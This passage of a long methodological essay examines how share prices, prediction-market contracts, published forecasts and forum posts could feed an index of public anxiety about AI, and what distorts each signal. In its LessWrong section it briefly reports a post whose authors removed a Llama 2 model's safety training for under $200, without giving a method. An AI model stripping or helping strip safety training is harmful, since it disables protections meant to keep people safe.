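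Shen attributes the result to regulation rather than to investors' worry about AI misinformation. A program had labelled the measure "misinformation", but Shen found that most of the articles behind its peaks were about AI policy: the passage of the European Union's AI Act, US executive orders and state laws, and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Shen concludes that a rise in the measure mostly means that the rules are becoming clearer, and that the higher return compensates investors for owning companies that suffer when the rules are unclear. Anyone who builds an anxiety index from automatically labelled news should read the articles behind its peaks before naming it.

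### Claims about named industries

Share prices are more useful for answering narrower questions. A newsroom could report, for example, that investors marked down the big card companies by three to seven percentage points more than the market on 23 February 2026, at a time of widespread worry about AI and office jobs. Readers can check every part of that statement. It is specific about whose view it reports and which businesses it concerns, and it doesn't rule out other causes.

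To make such claims regularly, a builder would choose an industry and publish a list of companies before the news arrives, because a list drawn up afterwards will always contain companies that fell. She would subtract the market's movement, compare the result with ordinary days, and check for other news about the same companies. A basket of presumed losers from AI is easier to interpret than a basket of AI makers, because a fall in the former usually means that investors expect AI to take business from those companies, whereas a fall in Nvidia has several possible meanings. Traders already follow such baskets, and Edwards mentions an "AI-doom basket" kept by Bespoke Investment Group.

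If a composite includes share prices, the abnormal return on a fixed basket of companies presumed to lose from AI is easier to defend than the Dow or a chipmaker's share price. Its sign should be reversed so that falls count as higher readings. The dashboard should label it as investors' expectations for those industries. Its weight in a figure called "public anxiety" should be small, or zero until surveys show that it moves with public anxiety.

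## Prediction-market prices and published forecasts

The price of a prediction-market contract depends on one stated event, unlike a share price, which depends on everything investors expect of a company. Contract prices change around the clock and exchanges display them as percentages, so they appear ready to use in an index without conversion.

The percentage is an expectation held by traders, who are not a sample of the public. Two traders with the same expectation can also feel very differently about it. Suppose a translator and the owner of a data centre both think there is a 30% chance that AI will cause mass unemployment within five years. Both would pay up to 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does, even though the translator may be frightened and the owner may be planning to build a second data centre.

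### How a price becomes a probability

A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to get back 40 cents on average, so she will buy at 30 cents. A trader who thinks it is 20% likely will bet against it by buying a "no" contract for 70 cents. Trading moves the price until the two sides balance, and people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability.

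How closely the price matches the traders' average belief depends on how they bet. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) summarises a dispute about this. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that if traders have "log utility", meaning they grow more cautious as they stake more of their wealth, the price equals the average of their beliefs weighted by their budgets. If a trader with $9,000 puts the probability at 10% and a trader with $1,000 puts it at 60%, the price is 15 cents, although the unweighted average of their beliefs is 35%.

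Manski showed that the price is less informative about traders' beliefs if they bet on whichever side looks better. Suppose they all have the same budget, stake all of it, and the price settles at 30 cents. For each pair of contracts, a "yes" buyer pays 30 cents and a "no" buyer pays 70, so 30% of the traders must be on the "yes" side. Those traders could put the probability anywhere from 30% to 100%, and the others anywhere from 0% to 30%. The average belief could therefore be anywhere between 9% and 51%. Few people bet everything they have, so real prices are probably more informative.

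The displayed percentage also leaves out the cost of trading. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 66% chance of a valuation between $1.50 and $1.75 trillion. A "yes" contract cost 68.3 cents and a "no" contract 37.3 cents, so a pair that pays $1 cost $1.056. The bracket from $2.00 to $2.25 trillion showed 7%, but "yes" cost 11.1 cents. A gap of a few cents matters little at a probability of 66%, but it can exceed the entire probability of an unlikely catastrophe.

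### Real money, play money and no money

People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and mostly with a play currency called mana on Manifold. Manifold says in the notes to its *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI* that users cannot cash out mana and that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site publishes a median that gives recent entries more weight.

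Betting real money gives traders a reason to be careful and to correct other people's mistakes, but it also gives the richest traders the most influence. Metaculus forecasters lose no money by being careless, but their wealth doesn't affect how much their forecasts count.

Some published forecasts come from very few people, even on job losses, one of the public's most common worries about AI. In June 2026, about 1,900 Metaculus users had forecast when the first general AI system would appear, but only 11 had forecast whether employment in knowledge-intensive US industries would fall by more than 1% in any month before 2030. They gave it a 6% chance.

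### Money locked up for years

Long waits for a payout distort prices in real-money markets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if something impossible happens within ten years. The "no" side is certain to pay $1 at the end of that period, but a trader who could earn 4% a year from a safe bond would value that dollar at 1 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or about $0.68 today. She will not pay more than 68 cents for "no", so she has no reason to push "yes" below 32 cents.

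The 32 cents is a ceiling, which the price reaches only if enough people want to buy "yes". The delay also lowers the price of near-certain events, since nobody should pay more than 68 cents for a dollar that arrives in ten years. Long waits therefore tend to move prices towards the middle.

Maresca describes another reason for this, from work by Antweiler. If a "yes" contract is worth 20 cents and sells for 18, a buyer expects to gain 2 cents on 18, a return of 11.1%. If it is worth 18 cents and sells for 20, a trader who corrects the error has to buy "no" at 80 cents and expects to gain 2 cents on 80, a return of only 2.5%. Traders with limited money will therefore correct a price that is too low much more readily than one that is too high. For likely events, the imbalance is reversed.

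Exchanges can shrink the effect by paying interest on open contracts. In early December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to US users with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket was paying 4.00% in March 2026, but only on 13 markets, which covered political and geopolitical topics such as the 2028 presidential election and did not include AI.

The table shows how high the price of "yes" on an impossible event can be before a trader gains by betting against it. The figures assume that the exchange pays interest on the contract's current value.

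| Years until the contract settles | 4% elsewhere, no interest on the contract | 4% elsewhere, 3.5% on the contract | 7% elsewhere, 3.5% on the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cents | less than 1 cent | 3 cents |
| 5 | 18 cents | 2 cents | 16 cents |
| 10 | 32 cents | 5 cents | 29 cents |

Interest solves most of the problem for a trader who would otherwise hold a bond, but much less of it for one who expects to earn 7% from shares. Maresca points out that many traders who are willing to take risks are in the second position.

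Measured distortions are smaller than these ceilings. Maresca reports that Page and Clemen found distortions of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points, using more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. In Maresca's own experiment, language models traded contracts that settled in either four days or two years. The longer wait distorted prices by only 0.72 points, and interest removed about 83% of the accuracy loss. The effect on a long-dated AI contract could well be larger, because the models may have traded more rationally than people do and two years is a short wait compared with ten. A five-point error is tolerable in an election contract, but it would be more than twice the probability of a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening.

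### Contracts that cannot pay the winner

As the post *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* points out, no one who wins a bet on human extinction will be alive to collect. Bets against the whole stock market have the same problem.

Suppose a trader believes there is a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity before the contract settles. A "yes" contract is worth nothing to her, since it pays only when she is dead. A "no" contract bought at 90 cents earns her 10 cents if humanity survives and otherwise loses her 90 cents that she could not have spent anyway. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, she will buy "no" at any price below $1, however pessimistic she is. If every trader reasons like this, the price of "yes" falls to almost nothing, whatever they believe.

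The long wait for settlement has the opposite effect and can keep the price too high. If a contract settles in 2100 and traders can earn 4% interest elsewhere, they have no financial reason to bet against even an impossible event until the "yes" price rises above about 94 cents. Because one distortion pushes the price towards zero and the other lets it stay high, almost any price is compatible with almost any belief about the event.

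Estimates on these sites differ widely. In June 2026, a Manifold market created by Dillard gave a 14% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2100, with 814 traders. A Metaculus question by the user lbiii (2024), which set the threshold at fewer than 5,000 survivors, stood at 2% in October 2025. Another Metaculus question, by the user jzima (2017), covered human extinction from any cause and stood at 1% in November 2025. AI cannot be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined, though the questions' different definitions may explain the mismatch. An index could show a risk up to fourteen times as high depending on which of the three questions it used.

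*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous creator of Manifold markets, says that extinction contracts "trade more like opinion polls". Their prices are of limited use in an index of public opinion because the traders are a few hundred hobbyists who chose to take part, and they are asked for a probability, not whether they are worried.

People have tried to design markets that let pessimists win while they are alive. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, traders bet on how high a risk experts will think people should have assigned to AI in 2023. The market pays out according to a poll of experts in 2100. It has attracted very little trading, and one user asked what should happen if the creator is dead by then. Scrooge McDuck instead offers a series of contracts on AI disasters of different sizes, most of which would leave many people alive to collect, but deciding which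 disasters count is difficult. If a laboratory uses AI to design a pathogen and it escapes, people will disagree about whether AI or careless staff caused the deaths.

### Thin trading, manipulation and wording

Polymarket's contract on whether the AI bubble would burst in 2026 shows what can go wrong with shorter contracts. ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* put the price at 21.2% in early June, 211 days before the contract was due to settle. Total trading had reached $2.27 million, but only about $1,500 of that came in the previous day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported that the price was down to 6% on 10 October.

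Most of this drop would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind, because less time was left for a crash. If the daily risk had stayed the same, a 21.2% chance over 211 days would have become about 9% over the remaining 82. Only the last three points of the drop suggest greater confidence, but a dashboard might report all of it as a large drop in worry. An index builder can avoid this by converting each price to a risk per month, or by moving regularly to a new contract with a similar time left.

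Some people who fear AI would welcome a burst bubble, as they would a fall in Nvidia's shares. The contract also depends on how the exchange defines a downturn. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) reports that South Korea's main share index, which is heavily weighted toward makers of memory chips for AI, fell a record 33% in July. The contract was cheaper in October than before that fall.

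Contracts on interesting subjects are often thinly traded. Armani found that people had traded $230 million on contracts about the valuations of AI companies, but only $124,000 on contracts about whether AI spending was producing revenue, such as those on Nvidia's data-centre revenue. One determined person can move the price in a market that small.

High trading volume does not prove wide interest. *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* (Capozzalo and Squiffs, 2026) reports that trading in "Will Jesus Christ return before 2027" surged after a Polymarket user accidentally contributed $70,000 in rewards for the market's traders in February 2026.

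Manipulators can profit by influencing the event that settles a contract. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes research on about 16,000 contracts that each settled on the price of bitcoin after five minutes. The researchers found bursts of bitcoin trading in the final seconds, followed by sharp reversals, which suggests that traders were moving the bitcoin price to win their bets. Manipulators can also move a contract's own price for publicity. The news item about the AI-bubble contract described the 94% chance of no crash to investors as backed by real money. If trading was still as thin as in June, someone who wanted a more alarming or more soothing headline could have moved the price with little money. There is no evidence that anybody did, but publishing the price in a well-known index would make such manipulation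 more tempting.

Some AI contracts depend on what one company decides to announce. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. In April 2026 it showed a 15% chance of this before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices reflect when traders expect an announcement, and OpenAI's lawyers and marketing staff may influence that timing as much as its engineers do. Employees who know the plans could also trade on them.

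The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In June 2026, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI in 2028 and the first general AI in 2033. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring, the median expert forecast was 2050, but for a stricter standard. That standard required a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and that most of the panel agrees is AGI. A newspaper could report any of these dates as the arrival of AGI.

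For some contracts, it is unclear whether a higher price is good or bad news. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) treated a pause as a threat to chipmakers. A worried reader might take the 40% as a sign that something dangerous had happened inside the company, or be relieved that somebody was finally slowing down. An index builder would have to decide whether a higher price on this contract raises or lowers the index, and either choice would be partly wrong.

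### Who chooses the questions

Even if every price were accurate, someone would still have to decide which events belong in the index. The best existing example comes from politics. Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) describes an index that Metaculus built with Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Bright Line Watch selected 39 indicators in six areas, such as electoral integrity and the rule of law. Each indicator is a question about whether a specific event will happen in a two-year period. The index is the average of the 39 probabilities, and a higher value means a greater predicted threat.

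The blogger Scott Alexander examined the index's design in Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. (He counts 153 questions, perhaps because the indicators recur for several periods.) Older democracy indices rely partly on experts' ratings, which a sceptic can dismiss as biased. In the Metaculus index, anyone can read every question and see how it affects the total. Forecasts also register danger before anything has happened. If the chance of a cancelled election rose from 10% to 50%, for example, the index would reflect it. Alexander reports that the forecast index for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%, a decline he hadn't known about and found plausible in hindsight.

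Experts can supply probabilities too. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares forecasts by Bright Line Watch's experts with what later happened. The advantage of prediction markets over expert ratings therefore comes mainly from asking about specific events, and less from replacing experts with a crowd.

Alexander worries about organised groups as well as question selection. He imagines a hundred Democrats joining Metaculus to give the most pessimistic answers they can. Metaculus told him that it has good security and that medians resist such attacks better than averages do. The point about medians holds while the attackers are a minority. But one of the questions he cites, on whether a party will keep an opponent off a state ballot, had only 86 forecasters. A hundred attackers would outnumber them and move a simple median to the attackers' answer.

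Alexander's main concern is who selects the questions. For example, Bright Line Watch asks whether the government will approve a $5 billion merger after a related $1 million payment to a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. Alexander points out that profiting from one's own crypto token while in office has so far been a Republican form of corruption. Leaving cryptocurrency out would have made the question better at detecting Democratic corruption. Including it could reflect a harder search for Republican misconduct, but nobody outside the group can tell whether it does. He objects that readers of an otherwise transparent index still have to trust the people who wrote the questions, though he does not accuse Bright Line Watch of bias.

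He is even more sceptical of the index's history. Metaculus filled in values for 2021 to 2024 by checking which events on the 2025 list had already happened. People who write such a list may prefer new threats and find old ones boring, so the earlier years can look safer than they were. He expects this problem to fade if the list stays fixed, because the politics of 2035 will not match the concerns of 2025.

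Suppose a builder makes an AI index by averaging the forecast probabilities of three harms, which are 60%, 40% and 20%. The index is at 40. If she adds a question on extinction at 2%, it falls to 30.5, although no forecaster has changed an estimate. An organisation that works on extinction would probably choose different questions from a trade union and get a different trend. A list written in December 2026 will also include the harms that made news in 2026. If the builder uses that list to calculate the index for earlier years, it will tend to rise towards the present, whatever the public felt.

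Letting the exchanges choose the questions isn't neutral, because they list what people want to trade and what they can settle without a dispute. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander asks whether Polymarket and Kalshi have the right questions. His list of important questions includes whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some questions on the list are very long-term or hard to settle. The worries that ranked high in the Annenberg survey, such as privacy and children's safety online, are also hard to turn into yes-or-no questions with a deadline.

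Someone building an index could draw its questions from the worries people report in surveys, ask people with opposing views of AI to agree on the list, and publish it before collecting any prices. They would also need a rule for adding questions later. The index would still estimate how much harm forecasters expect, rather than how anxious the public is. Metaculus carefully describes its own index as a measure of predicted threat and makes no claim about how worried Americans are.

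### Forecasters' expectations and public worry

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives good evidence that people who expect more from AI are not reliably more worried about it. If they were, forecasts could stand in for anxiety despite these problems. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

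The survey asked where AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which rates technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The survey also asked whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

| Group | Average expected level in 2040 | Change since summer 2025 | Expect a somewhat or very positive effect |
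|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.06 | +0.20 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.89 | +0.39 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.25 | +0.07 | 42.0% |

The public expected the least change and was the least positive about it. A composite that treated a larger expected impact as a sign of anxiety would rate the superforecasters as much more anxious than the public. It would also have shown a clear rise in the superforecasters' anxiety over nine months, although more than two-thirds of them expected AI to do good.

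Experts may be more positive partly because many of them work in AI and benefit from it. There must be other reasons too, because the superforecasters were even more positive, and forecasting skill doesn't give a person a stake in the industry.

Predictions about speed follow the same pattern. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. The groups differed less about personal life. The institute found that 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

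None of these answers measures worry directly, but they suggest that an index builder should prefer forecasts of specific harms to forecasts of capability. The arrival date of AGI is probably the most widely quoted AI forecast, but it would be one of the worst choices because hopeful and frightened people may expect the same date.

### A record that can be scored

Unlike the other signals in the composite, forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. A forecast market is well calibrated if, for example, the events it prices at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time. Maresca cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running academic exchange, with 964 polls from five US presidential elections. The market was closer than the poll to the final result 74% of the time, and its average error on the eve of the elections was 1.33 percentage points.

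The accuracy of market prices depends on the type of contract and the time left before settlement. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that the price of a contract on a single sports result behaves like a probability in the middle of the contract's life but not in its final minutes. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) finds that traders in Polymarket's daily temperature contracts overpriced unlikely outcomes mainly when settlement was far off. In the last twelve hours, they overpriced likely outcomes by nearly ten times as much. Researchers can check thousands of sports and weather contracts because these events produce results every day. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and accurate prices on football are weak evidence that prices on AI catastrophes are accurate.

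Forecasters can also be badly wrong about AI. AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.95 on this question and the experts 0.84. One miss does not show that they are poor forecasters, but because the probabilities were published, anyone can measure the error exactly and include it in their record, which nobody can do with the gloom of a forum post.

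Forecasts also react to evidence, which makes them useful beside a survey even if the two should not be added together. Suppose worry about job losses rises for six months while forecasts of job losses stay flat. Something other than forecasters' expectations would then be causing the worry, perhaps news coverage or experiences at work that forecasters had missed. If an index added the two series together, its total would rise slightly, and readers could not tell from it which series had changed.

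## Posts and comments on forums and social media

People can write on forums and social media that they are worried about AI, and explain why. An illustrator, for example, might post that she can't sleep because she has lost clients to image generators. With share prices and forecasts, an index builder has to guess what people feel from what they expect.

Turning millions of posts into a daily number takes five steps: choosing platforms, finding the posts about AI, counting them or scoring their tone, weighting them, and converting the daily totals into a series. Each step can produce a rise or fall in the index that is unrelated to worry.

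### Building a daily series

Wagner and Metzler (2026) describe a careful version of the method in *When the crowd speaks*, a European Central Bank working paper. They built a daily indicator of small investors' mood from posts on Reddit, a site divided into communities called subreddits. The indicator concerns investments rather than AI, but an AI index would need the same steps.

One study covered 14 subreddits about shares, cryptocurrency, commodities and the economy, which had 8.49 million posts between January 2015 and April 2026. An index depends heavily on which communities it includes. Mood was moderately correlated among the subreddits about shares, but had almost no correlation with mood in the cryptocurrency ones. Someone building an AI index could find a similar gap between a forum for programmers and one for illustrators. Plotting each community separately shows whether their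 moods move in different directions, in which case the average describes none of them.

Keyword searches are an unreliable way to find relevant posts. Wagner and Metzler first searched for company names and stock symbols, but a search for "F", the symbol for Ford, also finds unrelated uses of the letter. The word "agent" would cause the same problem in an AI index, because it also finds posts about estate agents. A fixed list of product names also goes out of date, so the count can fall while people talk about AI as much as ever. Reading a random sample of the matched posts every month shows how many are about AI, and a sample of unmatched posts shows which relevant posts the list misses. Wagner and Metzler eventually had a language model identify companies from context. They also dropped off-topic posts and those the model was unsure about, which left 4.16 million posts, about half the original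 number.

They first scored tone with FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, but it labelled a large share of posts neutral and missed slang and irony. They then used ChatGPT-4o and finally ChatGPT-5.1, which labelled more posts as positive or negative. The comparison puts FinBERT at somewhat of a disadvantage because it received only the titles, while ChatGPT-5.1 also received the text of each post.

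To test consistency, Wagner and Metzler had ChatGPT-5.1 label 73,669 posts ten more times. The new label matched the original in 88.9% of comparisons and switched between positive and negative in only about 0.5%. Most disagreements were between neutral and one of the other labels. This consistency is good, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. A model that misses the sarcasm in "great news, a robot is taking my job" may make the same mistake in all ten repeats.

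The model also labelled the emotion in each post, from "panicked" to "euphoric". These labels were less consistent, and Wagner and Metzler advise caution in using them for quantitative work. An anxiety index, however, needs the emotion labels most. Its builder should have several people label a few hundred posts by hand and compare their labels with the model's. The builder should repeat this test whenever the model changes, because a software update could otherwise be mistaken for a change in public mood.

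Weighting gives popular posts more influence. Wagner and Metzler use this formula, in which the score is a post's upvotes minus its downvotes:

weight = ln(1 + score) + ln(1 + number of comments)

The weighting formula gives a post with a score of 10 and 5 comments a weight of 4.2. A post with a score of 10,000 and 1,000 comments gets 16.1, about four times as much, and a post with no reaction gets zero. Adding scores and comments instead would have given the popular post 733 times the weight of the smaller one, and a single joke could have determined the day's reading. The weighted and unweighted series moved closely together.

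Replies are an ambiguous sign of agreement. Two hundred replies to "AI will take all our jobs" might come from frightened people or from people telling the writer to calm down. *Beyond Content* (2025) examines Reddit discussions before companies announced their earnings, and finds that positive posts were associated with higher returns only when they had not provoked controversy. Votes also keep arriving for days, so an index that uses them should count them at a fixed time after each post, or its past readings will keep changing.

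Finally, Wagner and Metzler add up the weights of the positive and negative posts separately. They convert each total to a standardised score based on the past 365 days, then subtract the negative score from the positive one. Suppose the positive total averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 400, and the negative total averages 1,500 with a standard deviation of 300. On a day when both totals are 2,400, the positive score is +1, the negative score is +3, and the indicator is −2.

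This usually keeps the indicator from treating a day with more posts as a day with more negative sentiment. If both totals rise 50% above their averages, both scores are +2.5 and the indicator stays at zero. But if the negative total normally varied by only 150, its score would be +5 and the indicator would fall to −2.5, even though the mix of posts had not changed. Comparing the indicator with the percentage of negative posts would reveal the error.

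Wagner and Metzler also made a version from posts about 41 companies connected with AI. It spiked when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The spike plausibly reflects investors' hopes, but counting it as relief in an anxiety index would have shown Americans growing calmer between two Pew surveys that recorded a sharp rise in concern.

The main Reddit indicator had a correlation of 0.39 with the following week's survey by the American Association of Individual Investors and 0.32 with the previous week's, so it seems to lead the weekly survey by about a week. Adding the indicator to a forecast based on the latest survey helped only slightly, reducing the typical error by just over 1%.

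### Members, posters and the public

A forum index involves three populations: the public, the forum's members, and the minority of members who post. The subreddit r/wallstreetbets had 19.9 million members in April 2026, but Wagner and Metzler found a median of only 263 posts a day since 2015. Even if a different person wrote each post, that would be about one in 76,000 of the April 2026 membership. More people write comments, but most members write nothing on a typical day.

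The members do not resemble the public either. According to figures that Wagner and Metzler cite, about 65% of Reddit's US users are between 18 and 39 and 63% are male. In the Annenberg survey, adults under 30 were more pessimistic about AI than those over 65, so a forum with many young users might overstate the public's worry. But Reddit also attracts people who like technology, and heavy users of AI were less pessimistic than non-users. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

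Pollsters who reach too few older people can give more weight to those who answer, but an index builder can't easily do this with forum accounts, which rarely list an age or country. The mix of posters also changes from day to day. Nearly 100,000 accounts posted in the communities Wagner and Metzler studied on one day in early 2021, at the height of the craze for shares such as GameStop. If an alarming AI story prompts thousands of worried members who normally only read to post, the index will jump even if nobody has become more worried. Tracking a fixed group of regular posters alongside the full total would help to separate changes in worry from changes in who posts, although regular posters are not typical of the public.

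### LessWrong after ChatGPT

LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has been a centre of discussion about AI risk for more than a decade and gets about 1.7 million visits a month. In a 2023 survey of its members, the median age was 29, 89% were male at birth and 57% worked in computing. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study David Harket posted there, covers posts tagged "ai-risk" and "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers collected 901 posts by 454 people and classified 884 of the posts.

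The researchers began by reading posts and found two main ways of writing about risk. In "abstract" posts, people argued about future disasters, such as a superintelligent AI that kills everyone while pursuing some harmless-sounding goal. "Tangible" posts were about current systems, and often about people misusing them to write malware or make weapons. In one tangible post, the writers reported removing the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

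To classify the rest, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each type. A program then scored each post by how similar its meaning was to each type's examples, giving 70% of the weight to the closest example and 30% to the average across all 32. It assigned the post to the type with the higher score. Three human coders agreed on labels for 40 test posts, and the program matched 85% of those labels. Before discussing the posts, the coders had agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Because the test used only 40 posts, the program's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

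The tangible share rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. On a continuous scale from abstract to tangible, leaving out the least certain posts, the shift was 0.41 standard deviations. The shift around the release of GPT-4 was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so the two comparisons share many posts and are not independent evidence.

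A count of "AI risk" posts would miss this change because it includes every post, tangible or not, and only the share of tangible posts rose, by about 11 percentage points. Narrower keywords could be more misleading. Someone who searched for "superintelligence" and "extinction" might conclude that worry was fading, while someone who searched for "jailbreak" and "malware" might conclude that it was spreading. The researchers nearly made a similar mistake. They expected posts containing "actor" to discuss whether language models can act on their own, but most were about human "bad actors".

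Neither type of post necessarily shows more anxiety, since people can write calmly about either kind of risk. The study shows what LessWrong's writers thought worth discussing, but it doesn't measure their fear.

It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the same people changing their subject. The researchers report that 94% of authors wrote in both categories when they included posts with low scores, but only 2.3% did when they kept just the clearest posts. The 94% is probably so high because many posts resembled both sets of examples a little. It can hardly mean that nearly everyone wrote a mainly tangible post, because that would require about 427 such authors, and the program put fewer than 350 posts in that category. The figures suggest that LessWrong had not split into two camps, but they compare categories rather than years, so newcomers who arrived after ChatGPT could account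 for some of the shift.

### The LiveJournal Anxiety Index

Researchers were measuring public anxiety from online posts before ChatGPT existed. *Widespread Worry and the Stock Market* (Gilbert and Karahalios, 2010) built an "Anxiety Index" from 20,110,390 posts on LiveJournal, a site where people kept online diaries. The posts came from three periods of 2008 that together covered 174 trading days.

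LiveJournal let users tag a post with their mood. Gilbert and Karahalios collected 624,905 tagged posts from 2004, of which 12,923 (about 2%) were tagged anxious, worried, nervous or fearful. They trained two programs to tell these from the rest. In one program, words such as "scared", "interview" and "hospital" counted towards anxiety, and "yay" and "awesome" counted against it. This design has an advantage over most later work because the writers labelled their own feelings.

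The programs caught only 28% and 32% of the anxious posts and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the others. Because there are about 49 times as many other posts as anxious ones, most of the posts they flag would not be anxious. The table shows what the first program would flag among 10,000 posts, and how the total would change if either anxiety or the rate of wrong flags rose.

| Situation | Anxious posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Total |
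|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of posts are anxious, 3% error rate | 56 | 294 | 350 |
| 4% of posts are anxious, 3% error rate | 112 | 288 | 400 |
| 2% of posts are anxious, 4% error rate | 56 | 392 | 448 |

In the first row, only 16% of the flagged posts are anxious. Doubling the number of anxious posts raises the total by 50, while a one-percentage-point increase in the error rate raises it by 98. Gilbert and Karahalios assumed that errors would be spread evenly over time. If so, they would cancel out in comparisons between days. But a season of job interviews or a popular hospital drama could easily raise the error rate for weeks. The index also had a blip on Valentine's Day, which may have reflected real nervousness but probably had little to do with the economy.

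The same arithmetic applies to any rare emotion. Fear of AI is presumably much rarer in everyday posts than anxiety in general, so an index of AI anxiety built from general social media needs a very low error rate. Modern language models interpret posts much more accurately than the programs of 2010 did, but the index's builder still has to measure their error rate.

Gilbert and Karahalios found that the index helped to predict the S&P 500 beyond what past prices and trading already showed (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about 3% of the time). When the index rose by one standard deviation, returns were 0.4% lower than expected. The evidence for the index's predictive value weakened (p = 0.108) when they added the VIX, a measure of how much traders expect the market to swing. They also warned that 2008 was an extraordinary year and that LiveJournal's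 users were not a representative sample. University of Illinois' *Karahalios Finds Blogs Can Predict Future* (2010) nevertheless quoted *New Scientist*'s description of their work as an index of "the US national mood".

Olaniyan, Stamate and Logofatu later analysed the same data in *Social Web-based Anxiety Index's Predictive Information on S&P 500 Revisited*. They objected that the original test assumed the market was equally turbulent throughout, which was far from true in 2008. Their more flexible test at first seemed to confirm the prediction, with a p-value of 0.017. But when they allowed for changing turbulence, the p-value rose to at least 0.349, which is too high to support the prediction.

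The index may still have measured anxiety, because LiveJournal's users could have been anxious without affecting share prices. But predicting share prices had been the main evidence that the index was useful, and nobody had compared the index with a survey of how anxious people were.

### Twitter mood and the Dow

A claim about Twitter became much more famous, and the paper that made it had 2,514 citations on Google Scholar by April 2017. Bollen, Mao and Zeng reported in 2011 that the calmness of tweets could predict with 86.7% accuracy whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average would rise or fall. According to Lachanski and Pav's *Shy of the Character Limit* (2017), the three researchers teamed up with a hedge fund that raised tens of millions of dollars. The fund closed within a year and auctioned its assets for about £120,000, after suggesting a price of £5 million.

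Lachanski and Pav bought tweets from the same months of 2008 and estimated that they had 90% of the original data, since the rest had been deleted. Using standard text-analysis programs, they could not reproduce the effect. They noticed that Bollen and colleagues had left out tweets from 2007 and early 2008 without explanation. When Lachanski and Pav included those tweets, they found no significant relationship between mood and the market.

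Lachanski and Pav attribute part of Bollen and colleagues' result to the number of tests run. Bollen and colleagues measured six moods, and only calmness predicted the market consistently. Lachanski and Pav mention seven statistical models for one of the moods. If each mood had seven, about two of the 42 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The replication was not exact, because the original mood-scoring program was private. But a measure that works only with one private program and one selection of dates is not a good basis for a public index.

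An index builder may be tempted to pick whichever design best matches past surveys. Choosing one of five platforms, one of ten keyword lists and one of four weighting rules gives 200 possible indices, and some will match last year's surveys by chance. Builders can guard against this by choosing the design in advance or by testing it on months they didn't use to choose it.

Social media posts can still track mood about the subject they discuss. *More than Words* (Adams, Ajello and colleagues, 2023) describes an index of financial mood built at the Federal Reserve from Twitter posts. The index correlated highly with the extra interest that companies pay to borrow and with survey-based measures of financial conditions. This makes sense, because people talking about finance reveal financial mood more directly than people tweeting about their day. By the same reasoning, posts that discuss AI are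 a better starting point for an AI index than the general mood of a website.

### Why attention and tone need separate lines

In *Market Signals from Social Media* (2025), Cookson, Lu and colleagues built two daily indices from posts about shares on StockTwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha between 2013 and 2021. One measured attention, based on the number of posts, and the other measured whether the posts were hopeful or gloomy.

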